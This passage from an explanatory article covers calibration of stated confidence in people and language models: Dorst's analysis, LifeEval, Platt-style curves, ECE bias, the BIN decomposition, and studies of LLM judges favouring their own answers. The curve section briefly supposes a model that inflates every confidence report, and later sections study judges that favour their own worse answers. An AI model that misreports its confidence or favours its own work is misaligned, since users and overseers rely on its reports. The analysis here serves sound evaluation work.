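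They also identified two reasons why a hard–easy effect can appear without any misjudgment. The confidence scale for two-option questions runs from 50% to 100%, so random errors near the ends can only push reports toward the middle. The overconfidence score is also calculated by subtracting accuracy from confidence, so if people get fewer questions right by chance, the set looks harder and their score rises by the same amount. In the random question sets from their own laboratory, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10-point fall in accuracy. Correcting for both problems reduced the rise to 2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

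These problems all tend to produce underconfidence when accuracy is above 75%, so overconfidence at that level would be much better evidence of bias. Juslin and colleagues found no human study with randomly drawn questions, accuracy above 75% and significant overconfidence.

Harvey reports that some overconfidence remains after researchers fix the selection problem. Sieck and colleagues (2007) agree that selection is not the whole explanation, but they describe a 1987 experiment that partly supports it. People became less overconfident after seeing their results on a few especially hard questions at the start of a test. That would be expected if they had started with a prior suited to easier questions.

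### When a poor record is evidence of bad reasoning

Even randomly chosen questions can turn out unexpectedly hard. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) asks when a miscalibrated record is evidence that someone's confidence was irrational. Suppose someone is 80% confident in each of 50 answers and gets 70% right. Dorst counts her as substantially overconfident if her evidence supports less than 75% confidence on average. If we thought there was a 37.5% chance of this before seeing her results, the results should raise it to 78%.

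This inference has two conditions. First, if we learned what confidence her evidence supported, we should be willing to adopt it ourselves. Second, once we know it, learning that she got one answer wrong shouldn't make us expect her to get others wrong. Suppose we learn something she didn't know, such as that the test was tricky, and expect even fully justified confidence to be 10 points too high. Then her getting 70% right should lower the chance that she is substantially overconfident to 22%.

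The total number of right answers is often information of this kind. Dorst showed this by simulating a judge who predicts coin tosses and can see each coin's exact bias, so her confidence is always correct. The biases are spread evenly between 50% and 100%. In simulated tests where she got 60% right, her average confidence was 72.7%, and where she got 90% right, it was 77%. Her score depends partly on how many of the coins are close to fair, which she can see, and partly on luck, which she can't foresee. Even a perfect judge therefore shows a hard–easy effect, so Dorst proposes comparing people with such a simulation instead of with perfect calibration.

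He tested this on 200 Americans, each of whom compared 20 random pairs of large US cities. On the questions that most people found easy, confidence averaged 85% and accuracy 92%. On the hard ones, confidence averaged 75% and accuracy 45%. A simulated judge whose confidence contained no error adjusted it to difficulty more than these people did. Adding random error to the judge's confidence brought the simulation close to the data, but almost none of its eight million runs had accuracy as low as people's on the hard questions.

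Linked errors explained the results better. Dorst gives the example of an urn containing 60 two-headed coins and 40 two-tailed ones. If someone draws one coin and tosses it ten times, 60% is the right confidence in heads for every toss, but either all ten will land heads or none will. Similarly, a person with an outdated geography book may be wrong about many cities at once. A simulation in which the evidence misled some people and not others fitted the data well, but Dorst chose it after seeing the results and warns readers not to rely on it.

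Misleading evidence could explain almost any record of overconfidence if we assume it was misleading enough, so an evaluator should be wary of that explanation. Language models can be tested more thoroughly than people, which reduces the effect of luck. With 20 independent questions, luck alone moves accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but with 1,000 it moves it by little more than 1. If errors within a subject are linked, adding questions on that subject won't help much, so the evaluator needs many subjects.

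### Eleven models on six sets of questions

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. They found confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%, but the gap depends on the mix of question sets. If we weight the published averages for each set by its number of questions, we get the same 9-point gap at lower levels (81% and 72%). More than half of that weighted gap comes from HaluEval, in which the models rated answers supplied by the researchers, half of them deliberately false. Without HaluEval, the gap would be about 6 points.

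The models' confidence varied widely on HaluEval, where 52% of the answers were correct. The prompt told the models that they had written the answers themselves. On average, OpenAI's o3 gave an answer a 54% chance of being correct, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave it a 96% chance. Claude had the relevant passage in every case, so it could have caught many of the false answers.

The models averaged 58.6% accuracy on the logic puzzles, but they fell into two very different groups. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and two Gemini 2.5 models got at least 95% right and had an average confidence of 94%. The other seven got 37% right on average, with an average confidence of 78%. Their accuracy was 59 points lower than the first group's, but their confidence was only 16 points lower. The weaker models may have been unable to detect their mistakes, but confidence that matched their accuracy on puzzles like these would have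 been far lower.

Overconfidence on the true-or-false trivia questions is harder to explain as an artefact. The models got 82% of them right, and scale limits and regression tend to produce underconfidence when accuracy is above 75%. Yet the models' confidence averaged 92%, and ten of the 11 were overconfident. Errors in the answer key or a prior suited to easier trivia could explain some of this, but sorting by difficulty cannot.

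### Difficulty that the question states

The sixth set, LifeEval, removes most of the doubt about what information the models had. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached, and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the correct probability from the US Social Security Administration's life tables. If a model guesses that a man who has reached 25 will die at 78, the correct probability that it is within 5 years is the share of such men who die between 73 and 83.

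Difficulty here is 1 minus the probability of success with the best possible guess. It is calculated from the life tables, so it doesn't depend on luck or on the models' answers. The slope in the table is the number of points overconfidence rises for each 1-point rise in difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls one point for each point that difficulty rises, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

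| Model | True probability of success | Confidence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.33 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 |
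| Average of six chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.73 |

The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time, so nearly all the models guessed well. They differed in how closely their confidence tracked the true probability that a guess would succeed. The correlation averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.48 for the chat models.

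Across all 11 models, confidence that a guess was within 1 year averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. Confidence that a guess was within 20 years averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%.

In the 50/50 example, shrinkage justified the same pattern because the model couldn't tell which questions were hard. In LifeEval, each question states the allowed error exactly, so that part of the evidence has no noise. A model might still not know how widely ages at death are spread. But if it underestimated the spread, it would be overconfident whether the allowed error was 1 year or 20, and if it overestimated the spread, it would be underconfident at both.

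We can check this by treating ages at death as a bell curve centred on the guess. The true probabilities imply a standard deviation of about 12 years at both margins. The models' average confidence implies about 3 years at the narrow margin and 16 at the wide one. For both confidence levels to be right, a third of people would have to die within a single three-year span and a fifth more than 20 years away from it. These are rough calculations from averages over many ages and models, but no single mistake about the spread explains both confidence levels.

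A better defence is that turning a margin into a probability requires calculation, which a model may do badly. If a model has evidence that its calculations are unreliable, it should shrink the results toward its usual success rate on such questions. That could explain the reasoning models' slope of 0.17, since their average confidence was within a point of their actual accuracy. It cannot explain the chat models' results, because their average confidence was 14 points too high. Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% whatever the margin. That might be reasonable for trivia, where it got 78% of the true-or-false questions right, but stating it for a 1-year margin ignores information in the question, which is a distortion even on a narrow view of what information the model should be expected to use.

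The reasoning models may have had better information, because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check answers for signs that models were using specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in fewer than 1% from DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, so V3 had probably learned much the same facts and failed to use them. Recalling the tables also isn't essential for a low slope, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a slope of 0.18 with almost no sign of using them. Excluding answers with any such evidence left the average slopes nearly unchanged, at 0.20 and 0.73, though only 35 to 45 answers remained for each of the three models that used the tables most.

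An evaluator could test the chat models further by asking about all four margins for the same person in one prompt. If their confidence then followed the margin closely, they must already have had the information needed to adjust it.

### Models and people on the same questions

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares people with five models, all long superseded. The researchers used logical rules to combine facts from Wikidata, an online database, into 10,000 yes-or-no questions that the models were unlikely to have seen. People recruited online answered questions from a subset of 2,000. The last column shows how many points accuracy changes for each one-point change in confidence. For a well-calibrated estimator, this would be 1.

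| | Accuracy | Confidence | Change in accuracy per point of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 2.57 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 2.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 0.67 |
| People | 66% | 70% | about 0.5 |

Prior mismatch may explain part of the models' overconfidence, because the questions were unlike those in their training. GPT-3.5 did worse than a coin flip, which suggests some of the questions were misleading. But people were nearly calibrated on average, and they chose 50% confidence for about a third of their answers.

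The steep slopes of GPT-4o and o1 suggest that the models' confidence was far too high and varied far too little. Sun and colleagues instead interpret the slopes as a strong Dunning–Kruger effect, because the models' overconfidence grows as they become less sure. But when o1's confidence dropped by 10 points, its accuracy dropped by about 28, so small changes in its confidence carried a lot of information. People's confidence varied too much, about twice as much as their accuracy, as in the noisy report at the start of this section. They were right 81% of the time when they said they were certain, and 54% of the time when they said 50%. Shrinkage toward a fitting prior would give a slope of 1, so it explains neither result.

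Users can easily misread such a narrow range. When o1 states 85% confidence, its accuracy is about 44% on the fitted line. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let people revise their answers after seeing one from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1. When the model was 80 to 90% confident in its answer, seeing that answer did not make people more accurate, but it raised their overconfidence by about 13 points, and by 16 points when they could also see the model's confidence.

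## What a calibration curve can and cannot separate

A calibration curve shows how often a model is right at each level of stated confidence. Sun and colleagues summarised their calibration curves with straight lines, which can give impossible results. Their line for o1 gives an accuracy of about −10% when extended down to 65% confidence. Fitting the line to log-odds instead of percentages avoids this and gives an evaluator two numbers, one for the level of the reports and one for their spread. These numbers narrow down the causes of a mismatch between confidence and accuracy, but different causes can produce the same pair.

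### Level and spread

The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)], which is 0 at 50%, 0.41 at 60% and 2.20 at 90%. The evaluator uses logistic regression to fit:

log-odds of being right = a + b × log-odds of the report

This is a form of Platt scaling, a standard way to correct a classifier's confidence.

| a | b | Right when the report is 90% | Right when the report is 60% | Reports are |
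|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% | 60% | Calibrated |
| −0.8 | 1 | 80% | 40% | Too high |
| 0 | 0.5 | 75% | 55% | Too extreme |
| 0 | 2 | 99% | 69% | Too timid |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 84% | 68% | Too extreme, but right at 75% |

In the second row, a report of 90% has log-odds of 2.20. Subtracting 0.8 leaves 1.40, which is 80%.

A constant prior mismatch produces this row. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right are the prior odds multiplied by a factor for the strength of the evidence. If a model reads the evidence correctly but starts from the wrong prior odds, the odds it reports are all off by the same factor, so its log-odds are all off by the same amount. For example, a model that usually gets 75% of answers right starts from odds of 3 to 1. On a test where it gets 57% right, it should start from about 1.33 to 1, so correcting its reports means shifting their log-odds by ln(1.33/3),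 or about −0.8.

If the slope b isn't 1, a nonzero intercept a doesn't indicate a wrong prior. The model in the last row is right 75% of the time when its report is 75%, and its other reports are too far from 75% in both directions.

### Different causes, same curve

Suppose a model estimates its chances correctly but then inflates every report by adding 0.8 to the log-odds. It reports 90% when its estimate is 80%, and 60% when its estimate is 40%. Its curve has a = −0.8 and b = 1, the same as the curve of the honest model with the wrong prior. Testing both models on more questions would measure the −0.8 more precisely but would not distinguish them.

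A prior mismatch can also move b away from 1. In the earlier 50/50 example, the model reported 82% on questions marked easy and 58% on those marked hard. If only 20% of the questions in a new test are easy, and the marks are still right four times in five, its accuracy falls to 70% and 52%. The fitted line has a = −0.11 and b = 0.63, so the reports look too extreme, although the model's only mistake is about the mix of questions. A prior mismatch produces a constant shift a with b = 1 only if the evidence is equally strong in both populations, and here a mark of "easy" is a weaker sign of a correct answer in the new test.

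The slope b is similarly ambiguous. Random error in the reports lowers it, and so does giving real evidence too much weight. Asking for each report twice helps to separate these causes. If the two sets of log-odds correlate at 0.9, independent random error alone would lower b only to about 0.9, so a slope of 0.5 would need another explanation.

To separate flattery from a wrong prior, an evaluator could tell the model how often it has been right on similar questions. A model with the wrong prior should then lower all its reports. If the model already had the right prior, the record adds no information, so its flattery should remain unless seeing the record also makes its reports more modest.

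*OptimismBench* (2026) includes a simpler version of this check. When 16 models had to infer a probability, 14 leaned toward optimism and two, both from Anthropic, leaned toward pessimism. When the scenario stated the base rate, every model reported it exactly. This is consistent with the lean coming from a wrong prior, but the models only had to repeat a number. A stronger test would also give evidence that the models have to combine with the base rate.

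### Miscalibration that comes from small samples

With few answers, even the shape of the curve is uncertain. If a model's confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, 200 answers give a standard error of about 0.17 for a, even with b fixed at 1. An evaluator would easily detect a shift of 0.8 in a but could miss one of 0.2.

Expected calibration error (ECE) has a further problem, because chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives those 200 answers, and the evaluator divides them by confidence into ten groups of 20. Chance alone moves the accuracy of a typical group by several percentage points, so the expected ECE is about 0.07. With 2,000 answers, it would be about 0.02.

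A small sample inflates ECE less when the model really is miscalibrated. If a model's confidence is 10 points too high in every group, its expected ECE on 200 answers is about 0.12. The measured difference between this model and a perfectly calibrated one is therefore about 5 points instead of 10.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times. With samples of 200 divided into 15 groups, the standard calculation of expected calibration error (ECE) consistently gave large errors, though the true error was zero. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) also found that this inflation is worse for better-calibrated models. The inflation can lead developers to choose the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues used a more careful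 analysis to pick the best of three methods for each of ten real image classifiers. Choosing by standard ECE led to the same pick for three classifiers, and choosing by an improved version did so for seven.

They recommend putting equal numbers of answers in each group, which reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses no groups. Its method learns a correction from some of the answers and measures how much that correction improves the reports on the rest. A correction that only fits chance patterns in the first set won't help on the second, so on average the estimate can't exceed the true error. The method can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

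An evaluator can also simulate right and wrong answers repeatedly, treating the model's stated confidences as the true probabilities, and calculate ECE each time. If a calibrated model would typically score 0.07 on that test, a measured 0.08 is no evidence of miscalibration. This matters for small tests such as Confidence Bench (ffrench-Constant et al.), which had only 50 questions in each category.

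### Splitting error into bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents the BIN model, which goes further than the calibration curve by estimating how much bias, information and noise each contribute to the Brier score. The model needs probability forecasts for many yes-or-no events, usually from two groups of forecasters, and the outcomes of those events.

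The paper explains the components with two tosses of a fair coin. Forecasters estimate the chance of two heads, which is 25% before they learn anything.

- A forecaster who sees the first toss says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. All the variation in these forecasts comes from information.
- Another sees two tosses and believes both count, although one is irrelevant. She says 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. Her forecasts have three times the variance but are no more closely tied to the outcome, so the extra variance is noise.
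- A third sees the first toss but believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time. His forecasts average 30% instead of 25%, which is bias.

For real events, the model assumes a hidden score Z\*, with a variance of 1, and the event happens if Z\* is above zero. Each forecaster has an imperfect version of this score, Z. The components are:

Bias = E[Z] − E[Z\*]

Information = Cov(Z, Z\*)

Noise = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*)

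The forecast is Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal curve. Satopää and colleagues estimate all the components together using Bayesian methods with a flat prior. They average the effect of changing each component over all six orders of change, because that effect depends on the other two components.

They applied the model to forecasts of world events made in a tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Reducing noise was the largest source of improvement in every comparison, even when the forecasters had training meant to reduce bias. They estimate that eliminating noise would cut an ordinary group's Brier score by about half, and that removing bias and supplying full information would each cut it by about a quarter.

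Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied BIN to an AI forecaster in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained copies of gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions about news events, rewarding each copy under a different proper scoring rule, and tested them on 965 more. The table shows how much of the comparison group's Brier score each component removed.

| Comparison | Bias | Information | Noise |
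|---|---|---|---|
| People: trained vs untrained individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| People: trained teams vs trained individuals | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| People: top forecasters vs untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b: logarithmic reward vs no training | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b: Brier reward vs no training | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |

For the AI model, the largest gain came from reducing bias, but the model may simply have learned the base rate. Only 27% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions resolved as yes, and the trained copies gave low probabilities much more often than the original did. BIN would count both a poor prior for this kind of question and a tendency to exaggerate as bias, so, like the calibration curve, it cannot separate the two.

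The choice of reward seems to affect the kind of error. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with a Brier reward and three times with a logarithmic reward, and the average Brier scores were nearly equal. The models trained with the Brier reward had more information, while those trained with the logarithmic reward had less bias and noise.

BIN can separate noise from a lack of information only by assuming that forecasters don't know about their own noise. Someone who knew how noisy her evidence was and shrank her forecasts accordingly would produce the same forecasts as someone with less information and no noise. In the last human comparison, untrained individuals had an estimated information score of 0.32 and a noise score of 1.02. With proper shrinkage, they would look like noise-free forecasters with an information score of 0.08. BIN's noise score therefore measures only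 the distortion from noise that forecasters failed to allow for, and proper shrinkage appears as limited information.

On BIN's scale, which is close to log-odds, these estimates imply a calibration slope of about 0.2 for untrained individuals and 0.56 for the top forecasters. Noise can't be negative, so the model never gives a slope above 1. This means it can't represent a forecaster who is too timid, which makes it a poor choice for modeling an AI system that hedges.

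The model also assumes that the hidden scores are normally distributed, that forecasters within a group have the same levels of each component, and that events are independent. Simulations suggest that mild violations do little harm. Satopää and colleagues warn against using the model for closely linked events, such as a set of economic indicators.

### Why an average of good forecasts is too timid

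Averaging forecasts can produce a slope above 1 even when no forecaster was timid. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that two coin tosses both land heads, and each sees a different toss. If both tosses are heads, each forecaster correctly says 50%, so the average is 50%, but their combined information puts the chance at 100%. If only one toss is heads, one forecaster says 50% and the other says zero, so the average is 25%, but the right answer is zero.

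The same thing happens whenever calibrated forecasters have different information. A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals the forecast's own variance. If two such forecasts, each with variance v, have a correlation of ρ, their average also has a covariance of v with the outcome, but its variance is only v(1 + ρ)/2. Regressing the outcome on the average therefore gives a slope of 2/(1 + ρ), which is 2 for the two coin watchers. With n such forecasts, the slope is n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], which equals 1 only if the forecasts are identical.

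The remedy is to push the average away from the base rate, using a slope fitted to past questions. For example, if an event has a base rate of 50% and two forecasters each reach 70% from independent evidence, the combined odds are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84%. This doubles the log-odds of their average.

Noise complicates the correction because it makes individual forecasts too extreme. Averaging them brings the slope back up, so the average might not need stretching. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of human forecasts helps almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and Bayesian methods of combining forecasts also reduced bias and extracted more information.

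Repeated answers from one model are a different case, because every copy works from the same material. Turtel and colleagues took the median of five forecasts from the untrained gpt-oss-120b, without stretching it. The Brier score improved from 0.186 to 0.179, but ECE barely changed, from 0.110 to 0.107. There would be more reason to stretch the average if each agent in an AI system searched for its own evidence. The evaluator should fit the slope to the combined forecast, because the individual curves don't determine it.

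### Asking the same question another way

A curve also depends on how the evaluator asks for confidence. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. When DeepSeek Flash stated its confidence along with each answer, it looked well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.03. When the researchers asked afterwards how likely the same answers were to be right, it looked underconfident. Its confidence averaged 78%, although 91% of the answers were correct, and ECE rose to 0.13.

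Smaller changes (rewording the follow-up question, or asking for the chance of being wrong) also shifted the two models' reported confidence by 4 to 8 points on average. These shifts moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold.

Repeating the question doesn't remove every error. Four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers came up again in all three further attempts, as did two of Sonnet 5's eight. Agreement between attempts can therefore be misleading, though these numbers are tiny. An evaluator who treated variation between attempts as the only noise would miss the mistakes the model makes every time.

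Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident when it isn't. Before Meyer and colleagues checked the answers marked wrong, DeepSeek Flash's accuracy appeared to be 86%. When a model gets nearly every question on a test right, a few such errors can account for much of the apparent gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers fixed and compared stated confidence with the probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer. They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. Measured after the bare question, the word probabilities averaged 15% and were below accuracy in 18 combinations. Measured after the original prompt, which asked for an answer and a confidence level, they averaged 73% and were above accuracy in all 20. The ranking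 of answers by probability also changed, and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. A correction fitted in one context therefore didn't work in the other.

In Kim and Kang's study, stated confidence also depended on how an answer was worded. On trivia questions, models gave the standard form of a correct answer 11 points more confidence than another accepted form. This isn't necessarily a distortion, because a model may not know that an unfamiliar name refers to the same thing. More worryingly, models gave the correct answer only 6 points more confidence on average than another model's plausible wrong answer, and in 22% of pairs they gave it less.

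Asking for several estimates at once doesn't reliably help either. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for five estimates with weights and took the weighted average. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a statement about a birdwatcher a 2% chance when asked directly, and its five estimates averaged 1.9%. Of 45 preregistered tests, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect was larger than the minimum size Jhang had set in advance, and it was an increase in error.

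A later experiment measured the effect of asking a model to weight its estimates separately from the effect of using those weights. On problems with an exact Bayesian answer, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 points, because the request changed the estimates themselves. Using the weights to average those estimates, instead of counting each equally, changed the error by only 0.05 points. Five numbers in one reply also depend on each other, so their spread is a poor measure of a model's random error.

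### When confidence mostly identifies the model

Some models' confidence varies little from question to question. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) had six models match three short exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. Average confidence ranged from 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Within each model, the correlation between confidence and being right ranged from −0.27 to 0.12, and only Claude Fable 5's was significantly positive.

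The published averages and standard deviations imply that differences between models account for about 60% of the variation in stated confidence. Within any one model, whether the answer was right accounts for at most 7% of the variation. *OptimismBench* found a similar but weaker pattern in forecasts, where the model accounted for 35% of the variation in optimism and the subject area for 4%.

Pooling models can therefore produce a curve that describes none of them. When Lee gave no background about the texts, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with 67% confidence, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with 88% confidence. A single line fitted to all six models would slope downward, even though Fable 5's own line slopes slightly upward. Evaluators should fit a and b separately for each model.

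A slope near zero means that a model's reports contain almost no information about which of its answers are right, so rescaling can correct their average but can't make them useful for choosing between answers. Lee's study is weak evidence that these models' reports are generally this uninformative. It used only three texts, chosen because the teenager's was the most formal and the oldest writer's was the most casual. A model that sensibly treats formal writing as a sign of age would be confidently wrong about these texts, even if the same rule worked well on a random sample of writers.

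## Whether AI judges favour their own answers

Developers often have one language model grade the work of others, because human graders are slow and expensive. Typically the judge sees a question and two unlabelled answers and picks the better one. If one of the answers is its own, it may pick that answer because it favours its own work, a tendency called self-preference, because the answer is better, or because it can't tell which is better and guesses. Since 2024, researchers have compared judges' choices with increasingly strict baselines to separate these explanations.

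### Win rates and right answers

The simplest measure of self-preference is how often a judge picks its own answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported that models favoured their own summaries of news articles, and that those better at recognising their own text favoured it more. But a model that writes better answers should pick them more often, so a high rate is not by itself evidence of bias.

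A low win rate isn't evidence of fairness either. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, Qwen 3.5 122B inflated its own scores more than almost any other judge, but it picked its own answer in only 30.2% of comparisons, because its answers were weak. Every judge in the study ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did.

Questions with known answers allow a better test. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on mathematics, factual questions and code. They looked at cases where exactly one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer on the mathematics problems, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time. Stronger models generally preferred their own wrong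 answers more often than weaker ones did, which the researchers see as a sign of overconfidence.

An unbiased judge could produce the same pattern. The two percentages imply that Qwen was right in roughly 96% of the disputes. If it couldn't identify the disputes in which it was wrong, it would do best by always choosing its own answer, and so would prefer 100% of its wrong answers. A stronger model has more reason to choose its own answer, so this rate should rise with ability even if no judge is biased.

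### Subtracting the verdict of independent judges

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of three other models as a "gold" judgment. The paper's DBG score is the rate at which a judge prefers its own answers minus the rate at which the gold judgment prefers them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's 52.3% of the time, but the gold judgment favoured them 54.5% of the time. Its DBG score was therefore −2.2 points, although its raw win rate might have looked like slight favouritism.

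The reasoning behind the DBG score assumes that a judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is how much better its own answer is, b is its bias, and σ is an S-shaped curve that equals 50% when its input is zero. The score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ), so it is zero when b is zero.

This model leaves out judges that can't detect differences in quality. A judge that guesses at random picks its own answer half the time, so its DBG score is 50 minus its gold win rate. That score is +42 if its answers deserve to win 8% of the time and −30 if they deserve to win 80% of the time. Guessing therefore makes weak models appear biased towards their own answers and strong models appear biased against them.

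Chen, Wang and colleagues found that small models had by far the highest bias scores. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) scored 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. They conclude that larger models are less biased, but a judge choosing at random would get about the same score as the smallest model.

The gold judges also make mistakes. On 100 pairs of answers, they agreed with human raters 74% of the time, compared with the 54% expected from independent choices with the same win rates. A judge that always agreed with the human raters would therefore sometimes pick its own answer when the gold judges preferred the other one. Based on the published figures, this would happen in roughly 22% of the cases where the gold judges preferred the other answer if the judge were the weaker model in the pair, and 34% if it were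 the stronger one.

### The evaluator quality baseline

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start by splitting the bias in two. Let A be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. Let W be how often it picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and R how often it does so when its answer is better. Then:

Bias = (1 − A) × W − A × (1 − R)

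The first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer though the other is better, and the second is the share in which its own answer is better but it picks the other. Suppose A is 0.6, W is 40% and R is 90%. The judge picks its own answer 70% of the time but deserves to win only 60%, so the bias is 0.16 − 0.06, or 0.10.

Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on W, but W can be high without any bias. Suppose a judge can't tell its better answers from its worse ones but knows that it wins 60% of comparisons. If it gives its own answer a 60% chance of being better every time, W and R are both 60%, each term is 0.24, and the bias is zero. As in the 50/50 example, the apparent favouritism comes from sorting the cases by which answer was better, which the judge couldn't tell.

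Their remedy is to test the judge on pairs in which neither answer is its own. For each question on which the judge's answer lost to a reference answer, they find another model whose answer also lost to that reference, substitute it for the judge's answer, and repeat the comparison. If the judge in the example picks other models' worse answers 35% of the time, only 5 of the 40 points in W depend on the answer being the judge's own. Those 5 points account for 2 of the 16 points of unearned credit.

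They applied this baseline to 16 models on nine datasets, reproducing the three studies already described and a fourth on reading comprehension. The judges included GPT-4, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all well behind today's best models. For each comparison, the researchers averaged the judge's probability of voting for an answer over both orders of presentation.

In the table, the middle column is calculated from the published figures. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended requests, and MMLU is multiple-choice.

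| Judge and test | Picked own worse answer | Picked another model's worse answer | Difference (points) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reading comprehension | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 | 2,341 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 | 145 |
| Gemma 2 27B, mathematics | 42.7% | 41.3% | +1.4 | 99 |
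| Qwen2.5 32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 | 873 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |

The first five judges show no significant self-preference, while the last four clearly do. Qwen2.5 0.5B, which had the very high DBG score, did choose almost at random. Across the 54 combinations of judge and test, 28 differences are significantly above zero and 21 are zero or negative.

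The paper's abstract states that the findings that remain significant cover 89.6% of total self-preference, its main figure, but the introduction attributes that 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty. The results support the introduction, because 89.6% is the average percentage by which the baseline reduces self-preference in the 50 combinations outside news summaries. In those 50, judges picked their own worse answers 38.8% of the time on average, only 4.8 percentage points more often than they picked other models' worse answers.

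Judges vary widely around this average, and subtracting the baseline changes which of them look worst. On code, Qwen2.5 72B had one of the lowest rates of picking its own answer when it was the worse one, but the highest excess after the researchers subtracted its rate of picking other models' worse answers.

The baseline also changes the apparent effect of reasoning. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. After subtracting the baseline, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit. Reasoning cut the excess over the baseline from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, but raised it from −2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5 14B on mathematics.

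The substitute answer must have lost to the same reference, but it can still be better or worse than the judge's own answer. This probably matters for the news summaries, where the substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4 may have preferred them because they were better, so a negative difference there is poor evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

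### Leniency, style and shared taste

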